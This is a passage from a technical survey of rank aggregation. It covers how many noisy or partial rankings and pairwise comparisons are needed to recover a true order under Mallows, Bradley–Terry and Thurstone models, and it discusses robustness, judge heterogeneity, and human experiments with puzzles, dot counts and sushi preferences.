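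| Rule (20 items, φ = 0.5, 5% failure) | Calculated requirement | Proven to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny and other majority-consistent rules | 57 to 67 | 149 |
| Borda | about 100 | 77,000 |
| Plurality | more than 8 million | – |

Borda loses some accuracy because it gives more weight to rankings that place a and b further apart, which is also why it put b above a in the opening example. A ranking with a ten places above b adds ten times as much to a's lead as one with a directly above b, though both are equally good evidence when the two items are adjacent in the true order. The extra weight only adds random variation. The loss of accuracy is smaller for short lists with a lot of noise. With seven items at φ = 0.9, Borda needs about a third more rankings than a majority vote to be equally accurate.

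### What simulations show

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* compares Borda and Copeland on 1,000 Mallows rankings of seven items, with φ set to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each computer in a network holds one ranking, and the computers find a consensus by repeatedly averaging their scores with their neighbours'. The two rules recovered the reference almost equally well at every noise level. The shape of the network mattered most, since averaging on a sparse grid was still incomplete after 10,000 steps.

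The design gives Borda and Copeland little opportunity to differ. At φ = 0.7 and below, 1,000 rankings are far more than either rule needs for seven items. At φ = 0.9, the normal approximation predicts that Copeland's majority votes misorder a given adjacent pair about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for Borda. That gap is easy to miss next to the errors from incomplete averaging. The result is good evidence that the choice between the two rules matters little when rankings are plentiful, but weaker evidence about small samples.

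*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) compared Kemeny with Borda, several other scoring rules and an estimator for the Plackett–Luce model, in which differences in quality determine how often one item beats another, using rankings of ten items. The maximum-likelihood rule for whichever model had generated the rankings tended to come closest to the true order. Kemeny's advantage therefore depends on the Mallows model being right. The experiment also split the voters into groups and applied each rule to every group. When a rule produced more widely differing orders across the groups, its order for all the voters also tended to be further from the truth. An analyst can run the same check on real data, where the true order is unknown, though it cannot detect an error that all the groups share.

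Some methods have a weakness that more data cannot remove. Sima and colleagues compared Borda with a method based on Lehmer codes, which record, for each item, how many items with earlier labels rank below it. The method takes the most common value of each count and converts these values back into an order. Its guarantee holds only for φ below roughly 0.62 on long lists. In simulations with ten items and φ up to 0.6, it did about as well as Borda when the labels happened to follow the reference order, but much worse when they did not. Analysts normally assign labels without knowing the true order, so they cannot rely on the labels following it. Borda also did better on 4,981 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The true order of sushi is unknown, so the comparison used the total distance to the rankings, which is the quantity that Kemeny minimises.

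## Incomplete rankings and separate pairwise comparisons

Few people can rank 200 items, so most ranking data consist of short lists or answers about two items at a time. The reliability of such an answer depends on how the judge arrived at it. If a judge ranks 20 items at φ = 0.5 and then reports only the order of the truly best and worst items, that order is wrong about once in 58,000 times. If the judge sees only those two items, the answer is wrong one time in three under a common model.

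### Revealing one pair or seeing one pair

Lu and Boutilier (2011), in *Learning Mallows Models with Pairwise Preferences*, assume that each judge has a complete Mallows ranking in mind and reveals each pair in it with a fixed probability, so the chance that a pair is reversed depends on how far apart the two items are in the true order. At φ = 0.5, this chance is 0.333 for adjacent items and 0.105 for items four places apart.

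The hidden pairs make calculations harder. If the reference is abc and a judge reveals only that a is above c, three rankings fit the answer. At φ = 0.5, abc has probability 0.5, and acb and bac have 0.25 each. Lu and Boutilier prove that such calculations are #P-hard in general, so a practical exact method for long lists is unlikely to exist. Their approximate method uses repeated insertion but places each item only where it fits the judge's answers. For the same three rankings it gives 0.444, 0.222 and 0.333, because it places b before using the answer about c. A further step that accepts or rejects each sampled ranking can correct the difference.

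Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos introduced the selective Mallows model in *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* for judges who see only a subset of the items. Each judge produces a Mallows ranking of their subset, with the same φ for every subset, so the chance of reversing two items depends on how far apart they are within the subset. If a judge sees only the 1st, 5th, 9th, 13th and 17th of 20 items, the 1st and 5th are adjacent in the subset. At φ = 0.5 the judge reverses them one time in three, although they are four places apart in the full order.

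The two models make the same predictions for items that are adjacent in the full order, because those items are also adjacent in any subset that contains both. Their predictions differ most for distant items. The selective model is hard to believe when the best and worst items differ greatly in quality, since it makes them as easy to confuse as neighbours. But the model of complete rankings implicitly assumes that a judge can use the other 18 items to avoid a mistake, which is impossible if the judge has never seen them.

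### How many short lists are enough

Let f be the smallest share of the judges' lists in which any given pair appears together. Under the selective model, the true order of m items can be recovered with probability at least 1 − ε from a number of lists proportional to

ln(m/ε) / (f × (1 − φ)²)

With n lists, each pair appears together in at least nf of them, and about ln(m/ε)/(1 − φ)² comparisons per pair are enough. The proof follows the majority argument for complete rankings. Its exponent is again four times too large, which changes only the constant. The method ranks each item by how many others beat it in most of the lists that contain both. In simulations with 20 items and φ = 0.135, the number of lists needed for 95 per cent success grew in proportion to 1/f, as the formula predicts.

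*Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* also gives a lower bound of order ln(m/ε)/β comparisons per pair, where β = ln(1/φ). The two bounds match for moderate noise, but when noise is high, the lower bound is too low, like the one Caragiannis and colleagues proved for complete rankings.

Longer lists therefore reduce the number of lists needed, but not the number of comparisons needed for each pair. For 20 items at φ = 0.5 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, 67 complete rankings are enough to recover the true order. If judges see two items at a time, 67 comparisons of every pair are also enough when the order is estimated by maximum likelihood.

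| What each judge does | Comparisons per judge | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks all 20 items | 190 | 67 |
| Ranks five items | 10 | about 1,300 |
| Compares two items | 1 | 12,730 |

Counting majorities is less efficient when judges compare only two items at a time. All 190 pairs then have the same error rate as adjacent items, and one wrong majority can make the final order wrong, so the method needs about 103 comparisons per pair. The maximum-likelihood order can often correct a wrong majority between distant items, because it can reverse a small majority that conflicts with larger ones.

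Recovering just the top k items in order can take fewer lists. If k is well above 1/(fβ), the number needed is at most of the order of

ln(k/ε) / (f × (1 − φ)²) + ln(m/ε) / (f² × β × k)

The first term is the number of rankings needed to order the top k items, and the second is the number needed to identify them. The second contains f² because a top item can appear in a short list next to one from far down the full order. With a million items, k = 100, f = 0.5, φ = 0.5 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the two terms are 61 and 1 without the unknown constant factors, compared with 134 for the complete order. The matching lower bound depends on k but not on m, so for a large enough k the length of the full list has little effect on the number of rankings needed.

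### Direct and indirect comparisons

Comparing every item with a few common rivals reduces the number of pairs to cover, but the order of adjacent items cannot be inferred this way if every pair has the same error rate, an assumption that researchers call noisy sorting. Suppose a and b are adjacent and z is any third item. Then z is either above both or below both. If it is below both, a and b each beat z with probability 1/(1 + φ). Exchanging a and b in the reference leaves both probabilities unchanged.

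Any set of answers about z is therefore equally likely under the two orders. If a beats z in 70 of 100 comparisons and b beats z in only 60, the difference is due to chance under this model and is not evidence that a is better. Only direct comparisons of a and b provide evidence about their order.

*Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument to larger groups. If no judge has compared any two items in a set, and the items occupy neighbouring places in the reference, reversing their order does not change the probability of any observed comparison. Even unlimited, error-free data therefore cannot rule out the reversed order.

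This affects some common designs. If judges compare 19 items only with one standard item, the data can show which items are better than the standard, but not how to order the items on either side of it. If judges compare items only within two separate groups, the data can't rule out that one group is entirely above the other or entirely below it. In the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, a chain of comparisons linking all the items is enough to order them.

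Assigning items to groups at random makes approximate recovery possible. Each group is then a random sample of the whole list, so an item that wins most of its comparisons within its group probably ranks high overall. Pananjady and colleagues prove that, with two equal groups, the expected share of misordered pairs shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. Exact recovery is still impossible. When 20 items are split at random into two groups of ten, on average ten of the 19 adjacent pairs have one item in each group, and the data contain no evidence about their order.

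Comparisons with third items do help if each judge ranks everything and reveals the order of one pair. With reference abcd and φ = 0.5, b is above d with probability 0.762 and c is above d with probability 0.667, so comparisons with d provide some evidence about the order of b and c. Measured by the KL divergence, one such comparison provides about a tenth as much evidence as a direct one. But a long list has many third items, so the indirect comparisons add up. If different judges reveal every pair equally often, the indirect comparisons for a pair in the middle of a list of 20 together provide about 1.4 times as much evidence as the direct ones.

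This is consistent with the earlier result that only a judge's order of a and b counts in a complete ranking, where the analyst already knows that order. When the judge reveals only the order of a and z, the answer is a weak clue to how the judge ordered a and b.

### Comparing randomly chosen pairs

In a list of m items, a randomly chosen pair is adjacent with probability 2/m, which is 10 per cent for 20 items and 0.2 per cent for 1,000. Under noisy sorting, each adjacent pair needs on the order of ln m/(1 − φ)² direct comparisons, so choosing pairs at random takes on the order of m² × ln m/(1 − φ)² comparisons in total. With 1,000 items and φ = 0.5, recovering the exact order with 95 per cent probability takes about 129 comparisons of every pair, or 64 million in all, of which only about 129,000 are between adjacent items.

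Approximate recovery is far cheaper. Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, study passive comparisons, meaning that the analyst cannot use earlier answers to choose the next pair. They prove that, with N comparisons of random pairs, the smallest expected number of misordered pairs that any method can guarantee is of the order of

m³ / (N × λ²)

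up to a maximum of order m². Here λ is the probability of a correct answer minus one half, which is half the margin, or 1/6 at φ = 0.5. If judges instead compare each pair at most once, with probability s, the rate is m/(sλ²).

A rough calculation explains the formula. Moving one item k places changes its order relative to k others. Each pair has about 2N/m² comparisons on average, so about 2kN/m² comparisons can help detect the move. Detecting a bias of λ takes on the order of 1/λ² comparisons, so the data determine an item's position only to within about m²/(Nλ²) places. Adding up this error over m items gives the rate.

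Doubling the number of comparisons thus halves the number of misordered pairs. As a share of all pairs, the error is of order m/(Nλ²), so keeping that share constant on a longer list requires N to grow only in proportion to m. Exact recovery requires many more comparisons because of the last few adjacent pairs.

The method that attains this rate is too slow for long lists, but Mao and colleagues also give a fast method that comes within logarithmic factors of the rate when λ is not too small. Mao (2018), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, explains the fast method for judges who are right three times in four. It splits the data into batches and counts each item's wins in the first batch. If two items have very different counts, it treats their order as settled. In the next batch, it replaces the noisy results for settled pairs with their known probabilities, 3/4 or 1/4, so the remaining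 noise comes only from pairs still in doubt. Repeating this narrows the range of possible positions for each item.

### Choosing comparisons adaptively

An adaptive design uses earlier answers to choose the next pair, whereas in a passive design judges keep comparing pairs whose order is already clear. The simplest adaptive design runs a sorting algorithm, which makes on the order of m log m comparisons, and replaces each comparison with a majority vote of about log m judges, for a total on the order of m log² m answers. In 1994, Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal reduced this total to the order of m log m.

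Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact constant. As m grows, the number of answers that is both necessary and sufficient approaches

[1/I + (1 + φ) / ((1 − φ) × log₂(1/φ))] × m log₂ m

Here I is the information in one answer, in bits. If r = φ/(1 + φ) is the chance of a wrong answer, then I = 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r). The first term arises because identifying one order among m! takes roughly m log₂ m bits. The second comes from checking every adjacent pair, with a chance of error below 1/m for each. The two terms are added because comparisons between distant items give no information about the order within a small group of neighbours.

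At φ = 0.5, the terms in the bracket are 12.2 and 3, so checking adjacent pairs accounts for about a fifth of the total.

| Items (φ = 0.5) | Comparing every pair equally often | Adaptive, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12,730 | about 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 64 million | about 152,000 |

The middle column allows a 5 per cent chance of failure. The last column leaves out smaller terms that can matter for short lists, so the figure for 20 items is only a rough guide. For 1,000 items, the adaptive design cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 400.

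Gu and Xu's algorithm first sorts a random sample of about m/log m items, which divide the ranking into sections. It then places every other item in a section using a noisy version of binary search, which repeatedly compares the item with one near the middle of the remaining range. Finally, it sorts each section, repeating comparisons enough to make errors very unlikely, and moves the few items that landed in the wrong section. Most of the repeated comparisons are therefore between items already known to be close together.

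Adaptive repetition also reduces the number of answers needed for a single pair. Since only the lead counts as evidence, the analyst can stop as soon as one item is far enough ahead. At φ = 0.5, stopping at a lead of nine takes 27 answers on average and gives the wrong order about 0.2 per cent of the time, about the same error rate as a fixed panel of 67 judges.

Adaptive questions do not remove the effect of high noise. At φ = 0.9, the constant in the formula is about 625 instead of 15. This increase, a factor of about 41, is much the same as for complete rankings.

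### When a repeated question always gets the same answer

Repeating a question helps only if each answer has a new, independent error. A person asked twice may make the same mistake, and a football league, Braverman and Mossel's example, cannot replay its matches to get new results. If the analyst has just one answer for each pair, a third of the answers about adjacent items are wrong at φ = 0.5. Under noisy sorting, comparisons with third items cannot correct these errors. The chance of recovering the exact order of 20 items is at most (2/3)^10, or 1.7 per cent, because ten disjoint adjacent pairs must all have correct answers.

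*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on a randomly labelled list, every method puts two items whose true ranks differ by k in the wrong order with probability at least φ^(2k−1)/2. The proof swaps the two items along with all their comparison results. No method can detect the swap, and it makes at most 2k − 1 correct results wrong, so the swapped data are at least φ^(2k−1) times as probable as the original data.

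So no method can reliably keep the largest displacement below the order of log m places. When the number of items m is even, the expected displacements also add up to at least mφ/4 places, which is 125 places for 1,000 items at φ = 0.5. The proof of this second limit again uses disjoint adjacent pairs.

The maximum-likelihood order attains both of these rates, but Braverman and Mossel's algorithm for finding it has only a very weak bound on its running time. Geissmann and colleagues worked out from the proof that the bound is a power of m with exponent 3 + 110,525/(1 − 2r)⁴, where r is again the chance of a wrong answer. At φ = 0.5, the exponent is nearly nine million.

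Their own algorithm, RiffleSort, achieves the same two rates in time of order m log m. It starts with a small random sample and inserts the remaining items in batches, roughly doubling the list each time. Every batch adds new displacement, so the algorithm re-sorts the list locally before inserting the next one. The guarantee requires an error rate below one quarter, which corresponds to φ below one third. It is not known whether an equally fast algorithm exists for every error rate below one half.

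Removing the remaining errors requires more judges, not more time or a better algorithm. If 67 judges each compare every pair of 20 items once, and their errors are independent, their answers are again enough to recover the exact order with 95 per cent probability at φ = 0.5. This holds even if each judge would give the same answer every time they were asked.

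## Judges whose errors do not follow the Mallows model

The figure of 67 rankings for 20 items at φ = 0.5 assumes that every judge reverses every adjacent pair one time in three, whether the two items are almost identical or very different in quality. An older family of models gives each item a numerical quality, called its utility, and makes mistakes more likely when two utilities are close.

### Models in which quality sets the error rate

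In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a judge perceives each item's utility with a random, normally distributed error and ranks the items by the perceived values. If a and b have true utilities u_a and u_b, and the errors have standard deviation σ, then

P(a above b) = Φ((u_a − u_b) / (σ√2))

where the capital Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, unrelated to the dispersion φ. Models of this kind, with any distribution of errors, are called random utility models.

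The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 uses a slightly different curve for comparisons of two items:

P(a above b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_a − u_b))

The difference in utility then equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the correct order to the probability of a reversal. The Plackett–Luce model extends this to complete rankings. A judge picks the first item with probability proportional to e^u, where u is the item's utility, and picks each later item from those remaining in the same way. Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2013) note in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* that this is also a random utility model, with Gumbel errors instead of normal ones.

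Suppose a, b and c have Plackett–Luce weights e^u of 4, 2 and 1. They come first with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, as in the Mallows model at φ = 0.5, and the two models also give the same probabilities to four of the six rankings. The models differ only when b comes first. A Plackett–Luce judge then ranks a above c with odds of 4 to 1, because the weights have not changed, while a Mallows judge does so with odds of only 2 to 1, because a and c are neighbours once b is removed.

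The next table compares the models when items are equally spaced in utility and each model orders neighbours correctly two times in three. Each cell gives the probability of the correct order, with the log-odds in brackets.

| Gap | Mallows, φ = 0.5 | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 (0.69) | 0.667 (0.69) | 0.667 (0.69) |
| 2 | 0.762 (1.16) | 0.800 (1.39) | 0.806 (1.42) |
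| 3 | 0.838 (1.64) | 0.889 (2.08) | 0.902 (2.22) |
| 5 | 0.934 (2.65) | 0.970 (3.47) | 0.984 (4.14) |

When items are equally spaced, utility models concentrate errors on neighbours even more than the Mallows model does. A Plackett–Luce ranking of 20 such items has 13.6 reversals on average, just under half of them in adjacent pairs. The corresponding Mallows ranking averages 17.3 reversals, 37 per cent of them in adjacent pairs.

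### Near-ties

Real items are rarely equally spaced. The sample sizes for exact recovery depend on the Mallows model's minimum margin, (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), but in utility models the margin can be arbitrarily small. If two items differ in utility by a small amount Δ, their Bradley–Terry margin is about Δ/2, and the number of comparisons needed to order them grows as 1/Δ².

| Difference in utility | Chance of the correct order | Comparisons for 5% error |
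|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.667 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 0.525 | 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 108,000 |

These figures use the normal approximation. Since the difference can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of comparisons is enough for every set of utilities.

Complete rankings help a little, because a judge's placement of a and b among the other items gives some information about their utilities. But under Thurstone's model, even a judge who reported the exact perceived values of two nearly equal items would provide only as much evidence about their order as 1.57 ordinary votes.

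### Forgiving errors between nearly equal items

Swapping two items of almost equal quality usually does little harm. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) therefore calls an estimated ranking ε-accurate if every pair in the wrong order differs in utility by less than ε. Here ε is a tolerance for differences in quality, whereas in the earlier sections it was a failure probability. If ten items all lie within ε of one another, any order of them is acceptable.

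Their results cover random utility models in which the errors are independent, have the same distribution for every item and have a variance of at most V. The distribution must also be log-concave, which includes the normal, logistic and Gumbel distributions but excludes those with very heavy tails. For complete rankings, the number needed is of the order of

V/ε²

apart from logarithmic factors, and the number of items appears only inside a logarithm. Alovisetti and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on V/ε² in the worst case.

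The algorithm first counts how often each item ranks above each other item. If two utilities differ by at least ε, the better item's true share of these comparisons is at least 1/2 + η/2, where η is the smaller of 2/3 and ε/√(6V). The algorithm collects rankings until it can estimate every share to within η/4. It then fixes the order of each pair in which one item's estimated share exceeds 1/2 + η/4, and arranges the remaining pairs in any order consistent with those. With high probability, the utilities of an undecided pair differ by less than ε, so either order is acceptable. The algorithm requires V but not the shape of the error distribution.

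If judges name only their favourite item, the number of answers rises to the order of

V/(P_min × ε²)

where P_min is the smallest probability with which any item comes first. Among 20 equally spaced items with odds of 2 to 1 between neighbours, the last item comes first about once in a million times. The bound is then about a million times larger than for complete rankings, for the same reason that plurality fails to order the bottom of a Mallows list.

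An earlier bound by Saha and Gopalan measures errors by differences in the weights e^u instead of the utilities, so it does not contain P_min. Two items with weights 0.004 and 0.001 differ by only 0.003, so swapping them counts as a negligible error. But their utilities differ by 1.39, and a judge who compared them directly would get the order right four times in five.

### What still works when the model is wrong

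The Mallows, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models all satisfy stochastic transitivity, which means that if a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a beats c at least half the time. Clémençon and Irurozki (2026) explain in *Beyond Kemeny Medians* that when there are also no exact ties, the pairwise majorities in the whole population form a single order, which both the Kemeny and Copeland rules return. With enough independent rankings, an analyst who uses either rule will therefore reach the correct order without knowing which of these models is right.

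How soon this happens depends on the pair whose probability is closest to one half. If every pairwise probability differs from one half by at least some h > 0, the Kemeny order's expected distance to a new ranking approaches the minimum at a rate of 1/n, compared with 1/√n in general. The Mallows model guarantees such an h, which is 1/6 at φ = 0.5. In the Bradley–Terry model, h may be very small if the closest pair is nearly even.

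A method designed for one model can do badly on data from another. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* found this with complete rankings, and *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) with incomplete ones. On data from the Mallows model, an estimator based on Bradley–Terry lost accuracy, while Copeland did much better than all other methods. A likely reason is that Mallows probabilities depend only on the order of the items, so an estimator based on Bradley–Terry estimates numerical scores that the Mallows model doesn't contain.

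Judges can also differ in skill. In *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, Zhang and Chen (2025) assume only that each judge scores the items independently and is more likely to be right than wrong about every pair. Their method chooses the order that agrees with as many of the judges' comparisons as possible. For complete rankings this is the Kemeny rule, so the rule does not need judges to share a φ, or even to have one.

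Zhang and Chen's bound on the number of misordered pairs is on the order of m³ × ln m/(N × q²), where m is the number of items, N is the number of comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and q is the smallest margin of any judge on any pair. This is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate for noisy sorting. But one judge who guesses on one pair reduces q almost to zero and makes the guarantee useless, even if every other judge is reliable. The method may still do well in that case.

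### A separate dispersion for each item

The generalized Mallows model, which Fligner and Verducci introduced in 1986, keeps the reference ranking but replaces the single φ with a separate dispersion φ_j for each position. *Consensus ranking under the exponential model* (2012) uses a version in which the number of worse items that a judge ranks above the j-th item is r with probability proportional to φ_j^r. These counts are independent, and if all the dispersions are equal, this is the ordinary Mallows model. If φ_j is small for the first few items and larger for the rest, the model can describe judges who agree about the best items and mostly guess about the others.

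Relaxing the assumption in this way can mislead majority rules. In a long list, a judge reverses the items in positions j and j + 1 with probability

φ_j × (1 − φ_(j+1)) / (1 − φ_j × φ_(j+1))

If φ_j is 0.8 and φ_(j+1) is 0.5, this probability is two thirds. The reference is still the most probable single ranking, but most judges put these two items in the opposite order, so collecting more rankings makes a majority for the wrong order more likely. This cannot happen to adjacent items if the dispersion stays the same or rises from the top of the list to the bottom.

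### Learning how costly a long move is

The Kendall tau distance also fixes how unlikely a large error is compared with a small one. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* replaces this distance with the sum of |places moved|^α over all items and estimates α from the data. A larger α makes long moves less likely. The estimated α was about 1.09 for rankings of American college basketball teams and about 0.44 for rankings of college football teams.

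Suppose that two items ten places apart swap and all the others stay where they are. Under the Kendall tau distance, this swap counts 19 times as much as swapping two neighbours. It counts about 12 times as much with the basketball value of α, and less than three times as much with the football value. Large errors are therefore much more common in the football rankings, relative to small ones, than the ordinary Mallows model allows. The paper's sampling method is proven accurate only for α of at least 1, so the football fit lacks that guarantee.

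### Longer lists

In the Mallows model with a fixed φ, a smaller share of pairs is reversed, on average, as lists get longer. Real lists do not follow this pattern, so Boehmer and colleagues recommend a normalized version of the model in most cases. In this version, the analyst chooses the expected share of reversed pairs and then calculates the φ that produces it for the given number of items.

The two versions make a list longer in different ways. With a fixed φ, each new item is worse than all the existing ones. The normalized version behaves more as if the new items had random quality and fell between the existing ones. In a simulation, Boehmer and colleagues generated rankings of 200 items, deleted items at random, and compared the shortened rankings with ones generated at that length. The plurality winner's support was nearly the same in both sets under the normalized version but very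 different with a fixed φ. They suggest that a fixed φ may still suit lists such as the top smartphones, where a longer list adds weaker products.

Exact recovery becomes much harder on long lists if the share of reversed pairs, rather than φ, stays fixed as the list grows. A ranking of 20 items at φ = 0.5 reverses 9.1 per cent of pairs on average. Keeping this share for 200 items requires a φ of about 0.91, at which judges order neighbours correctly only 52 per cent of the time. By the normal approximation, recovering the exact order with 95 per cent probability then takes at least 4,600 rankings, compared with about 100 if φ stays at 0.5. With a fixed share, 1 − φ shrinks in proportion to 1/m for a list of m items, so the number of rankings needed grows roughly as m² × ln m, instead of ln m with a fixed φ.

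Values of φ from lists of different lengths are also hard to compare. Boehmer and colleagues imagine a company that fits φ = 0.5 to rankings of five conventional advertisements and φ = 0.9 to rankings of 25 provocative ones. The expected shares of reversed pairs are 25 and 35 per cent, so if the company compared the values of φ directly, it could overestimate how much more opinions vary about the provocative advertisements.

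### Groups with different opinions

If judges want different things, there may be no single order to recover. Suppose 60 per cent of a population has one reference ranking, 40 per cent has exactly the opposite one, and φ is 0.5 in both groups. About 53 per cent of rankings will then put an adjacent pair in the larger group's order. Finding that order for one pair with a 5 per cent chance of error takes about 600 rankings, compared with 22 if everyone shared one reference ranking, and the result describes only the larger group.

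If the groups are equal in size, only correlations between judges' answers on different pairs can reveal them. If the reference orders are abcd and dcba and there is little noise, nearly all judges who put a above b also put c above d, and nearly all the others reverse both. For lists of fixed length and high noise, Mao and Wu show that halving 1 − φ multiplies the number of rankings needed by 16 with two or three equally large groups, and by 64 with four to seven. Separating several groups of unreliable judges can therefore require an impractical number of rankings.

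Clémençon and Irurozki summarise a divided population without assuming a noise model for each group. Their algorithm builds a decision tree that splits the rankings by questions such as whether a is above b, and finds a Kemeny order for each branch. A tree with no splits gives a single consensus. Adding splits describes the data more closely but leaves fewer rankings for estimating each order.

### Errors that judges share

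Adding judges averages out independent errors, but not errors that all judges share. Suppose answer a is better than answer b by 0.3 in Bradley–Terry utility, but b's length impresses every judge and adds 0.5 to its apparent utility. Each judge then prefers a 45 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong with probability 69 per cent for 25 judges and 99.9 per cent for 1,001 judges.

The statistical case for the Kemeny rule also depends on voters' errors being independent. Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asks which voting rules are the maximum-likelihood rule for some model of voters' errors. If voters err independently given the correct outcome, only some common rules qualify. If their errors may depend on one another in any way, every rule qualifies, so maximum likelihood alone gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

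*Noise Calibration and Exact Recovery for Multiview Ordinal Rearrangement Data* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies how to sort people into groups by their rankings, which is a different problem from recovering a true order. When one personal effect influences all of a person's answers, longer lists never remove all of the error, but an additional source of ordinal information reduces it. For judges who share a bias about quality, the equivalent would be adding items with known answers, or judges who are unlikely to have the same misconception.

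### Corrupted rankings

Some judges may answer dishonestly or coordinate their answers. In *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, Liu and Moitra (2021) allow an adversary to see all the honest Mallows rankings and then replace a share c of them with any rankings. Exact recovery can then become impossible, even with unlimited data.

Suppose a is directly above b in the true order. At φ = 0.5, a is above b in two thirds of honest rankings. If the adversary swaps the two items in one sixth of all the rankings, choosing only from those with a above b, each order appears in half the rankings. When b is truly above a, the opposite swaps produce identical-looking data, so no method can tell the two cases apart. The share the adversary must change is half the margin between the two orders, (1 − φ)/(2(1 + φ)), which is only 2.6 per cent at φ = 0.9. Below that share, pairwise majorities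 still recover the exact order if there are enough rankings.

Above that share, a coordinated attack can damage the whole list at once. At φ = 0.95, replacing 5 per cent of the rankings with the exact opposite of the reference overturns the majority on every adjacent pair, however long the list is. Liu and Moitra prove that a better method can keep the error small. They measure it by squaring the number of places each item is from its true position, adding up the squares and taking the square root. For c below 10 per cent, their estimate has an error of at most a constant times

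c × ln(1/c) / (1 − φ)

The bound does not depend on the number of items. With c = 0.05 and φ = 0.95, it is 3.0 times the constant. If the constant were 1, the bound would allow at most four swaps of separate adjacent pairs in the whole list.

The method looks for groups of rankings that make the items' positions vary together more than honest Mallows rankings would, and reduces their influence. Estimating the normal variation requires an estimate of the reference ranking, so the algorithm alternates between improving the two estimates. The guarantee requires on the order of (m/c)² rankings for m items, apart from logarithmic factors. For 20 items and c = 0.05 this is 160,000 rankings, so the result mainly shows what is possible with very large data sets.

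### Experiments with a known order

Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) tested how people err in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* by giving paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two ranking tasks with known answers. In one, workers ranked four sliding-tile puzzles by the minimum number of moves from the solution. The closest puzzle was 5, 7, 9 or 11 moves away, depending on the difficulty, and each of the others was three moves further than the one before. In the other task, workers ranked four pictures by the number of dots. The first picture had 200 dots, and each of the others had 3, 5, 7 or 9 more than the one before, again depending on the difficulty.

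Each task had 40 sets of items at each level and about 20 rankings of every set, or about 3,200 rankings in all. The layout was random, so that careless workers would not all favour the same order. Mao, Procaccia and Chen then drew random groups of ten rankings of the same set and compared the true order with the results of five methods: plurality, Borda, Kemeny, an estimator based on Thurstone's model, and maximin, which sorts the items by their worst result against any rival.

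Simulations repeated the comparison on 100,000 data sets at each of several noise levels, using the Mallows and Thurstone models. Plurality was always the worst at finding the best item. For the complete order, Borda was nearly always the best of the simple rules, but Kemeny did slightly better on Mallows data with φ below about 0.67. With more noise, Borda put fewer pairs in the wrong order than Kemeny, which is possible because Kemeny's guarantee covers only recovering the exact order.

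The workers' rankings gave different results. Borda was consistently among the worst rules for finding the best item, and plurality was never the worst. For recovering the complete order, plurality and maximin made clearly more mistakes than the other three rules, as in the simulations, but none of those three was clearly ahead. Mao, Procaccia and Chen conclude that the standard noise models do not reliably predict which rule will work best on people's rankings.

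Unequal effort partly explains why the puzzle results departed from the simulations. Most workers compared the puzzles in their heads, but some used pencil and paper, some built a physical puzzle, and a few wrote programs to find the exact answers. The dot task offered fewer ways to gain an advantage, so its departure is more surprising.

Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues reanalysed the same rankings with a more flexible form of Thurstone's model, which gives each item its own utility and its own error variance. At every level of the puzzle task, workers were better at ordering the two puzzles nearest the solution than the two furthest from it, although the puzzles in each pair differed by three moves. In the dot task, the three adjacent pairs were about equally hard at the easier levels, as the Mallows model predicts. At the hardest level, workers were more certain about the pictures with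 the fewest and the most dots than about those in between.

These patterns may explain why plurality did well on the puzzles. Plurality counts only workers' choice of the nearest puzzle, which was their most accurate judgment, while Borda also counts their much less reliable placements of the others. In both tasks, the error rate also depended on more than position. Workers made more mistakes about adjacent pairs as the differences in dots became smaller or the puzzles moved further from the solution, although there were always four items.

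### Rankings of sushi

Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted the Mallows model, Plackett–Luce and their flexible Thurstone model to a widely used dataset in which 5,000 people in Japan ranked ten kinds of sushi. For each pair of items, they compared the predicted probability that one is preferred to the other with the share of people who preferred it. The Mallows predictions were systematically too high for some pairs and too low for others. The Plackett–Luce predictions were also significantly off, while those of the flexible model matched the shares closely. The flexible model has only 20 parameters, so overfitting to 5,000 rankings is not a serious concern.

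In the flexible model, people rank toro (fatty tuna), the favourite, above maguro (tuna), the second item, with probability 0.692. They rank maguro above ebi (shrimp), the third, with probability only 0.554. A Mallows model would need a φ of 0.45 for the first pair and 0.81 for the second. It takes about 16 people to order the first pair correctly 95 per cent of the time, and about 230 to order the second as reliably. Toro and the least popular item, kappa-maki (cucumber roll), are clearly separated from their neighbours in the ranking, but many adjacent pairs in the middle are close to even.

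People also disagree more about some items than others. Uni (sea urchin) has the largest variance and tekka-maki (tuna roll) the smallest. Some people love uni and others dislike it, while most people place tuna roll in the middle. Vitelli and colleagues model the same 5,000 rankings as a mixture of six groups, each with its own Mallows model, and measure distance by the total number of places that items move. Uni's large variance and separate groups of people who like and dislike it may describe the same disagreement.

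### Whether errors concentrate on neighbours

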